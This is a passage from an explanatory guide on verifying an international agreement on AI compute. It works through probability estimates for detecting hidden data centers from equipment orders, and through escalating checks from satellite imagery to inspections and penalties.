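The guide also warns that people are poor at thinking of every possible explanation. The table omits one of them, government priority orders. IFP, a US think tank, recommends using the Defense Production Act to put contracts for gas turbines, transformers and other scarce equipment ahead of other customers' orders. If the US government did this, other American buyers would wait longer even if nothing had changed in China.

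### What finding nothing is worth

A lack of suspicious orders should lower the estimate that a hidden site exists, and should lower it more if monitoring was likely to detect such a site. Suppose the verifier starts the year with an estimate of 10%, investigates every flag and finds no hidden site. If the system catches 90% of hidden sites, the estimate should fall to 1.1%. If it catches only 10%, as might happen in a country that makes its own equipment, the estimate should fall only to 9.1%.

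Several years in a row without a discovery are weaker evidence against a hidden site than they seem. Suppose the estimate starts at 10%, there is a 50% chance that any hidden builder stockpiled everything before the agreement and will never place an order, and monitoring catches other builders 90% of the time each year. One year without a discovery lowers the estimate to 5.8%. Further years without one bring it closer to 5.3% but never below, because the remaining risk comes almost entirely from builders who have nothing left to buy.

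To lower the estimate further, the verifier needs evidence that doesn't depend on new orders, such as power records, satellite images or an audit of old sales. Even with all of these, some doubt would remain, although Koopmanschap and Barten consider a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents difficult to conceal.

A missing order can be more informative. If a buyer orders transformers and chillers suitable for the reference cluster but no order for network equipment follows within a year, the purchases are more likely to be for a factory than a data center. The verifier should still check whether the buyer could have stockpiled network equipment earlier, since switches and transceivers take up little space.

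### From a flagged order to an inspection

A 1.8% chance is far too low to justify an accusation, but it may justify a visit. A flagged order is almost 90 times more likely to be the covert one than an order picked at random from the 5,000, which has a 0.02% chance. Visiting the destinations of all 51 or so flagged orders each year would catch the covert order 90% of the time, if inspectors recognize a data center when they see one.

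Governments might not accept 50 unnecessary inspections a year, so the verifier could start with less intrusive checks. Suppose that checking satellite images clears 80% of the innocent orders but also 20% of the covert ones. Suppose that questioning the buyers then clears 80% of the remaining innocent orders, but that the verifier also believes false explanations for 25% of the remaining covert ones.

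| Checks before inspection | Innocent sites inspected a year | Chance of catching the covert order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 90% |
| Satellite images | 10 | 72% |
| Satellite images, then questions | 2 | 54% |

Each check reduces the number of inspections needed but gives a covert builder another chance to escape detection. The verifier could catch some of the builders it missed by inspecting a random sample of the orders it has cleared. This would also make inspections less insulting, because a visit would no longer imply suspicion.

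Satellite images are a sensible place to start because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, they require no cooperation from the country. Aircraft can take more detailed pictures, but a government can close its airspace. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed data centers because the chips give off so much heat. Images are less useful for underground sites, and Scher and Thiergart caution that some methods of detecting underground construction can't distinguish a data center from anything else. A normal-looking image should therefore not end the investigation if the order went to a mine or a large factory.

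For the later steps, Baker and colleagues list several responses to ambiguous evidence, from mildest to most severe. The verifier would first ask for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. If doubts remained, it would investigate the company or site in question more closely, with more interviews and inspections than it could carry out everywhere. It could then ask for access that the agreement does not normally allow. Honest buyers would also have a reason to declare their orders carefully, to avoid the trouble and expense of an investigation.

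Two of the more drastic options on their list fit equipment orders poorly. The verifier could demand that a country switch off its declared AI clusters during an investigation, but that would not stop a hidden one. Parties could also impose partial penalties for ambiguous violations, to deter a country from committing many small ones. But in the example, a penalty for a single flagged order would fall on an innocent buyer more than 98% of the time. Refusing an inspection would be a much better reason for a penalty, because an honest buyer can usually clear up the matter by letting inspectors in.
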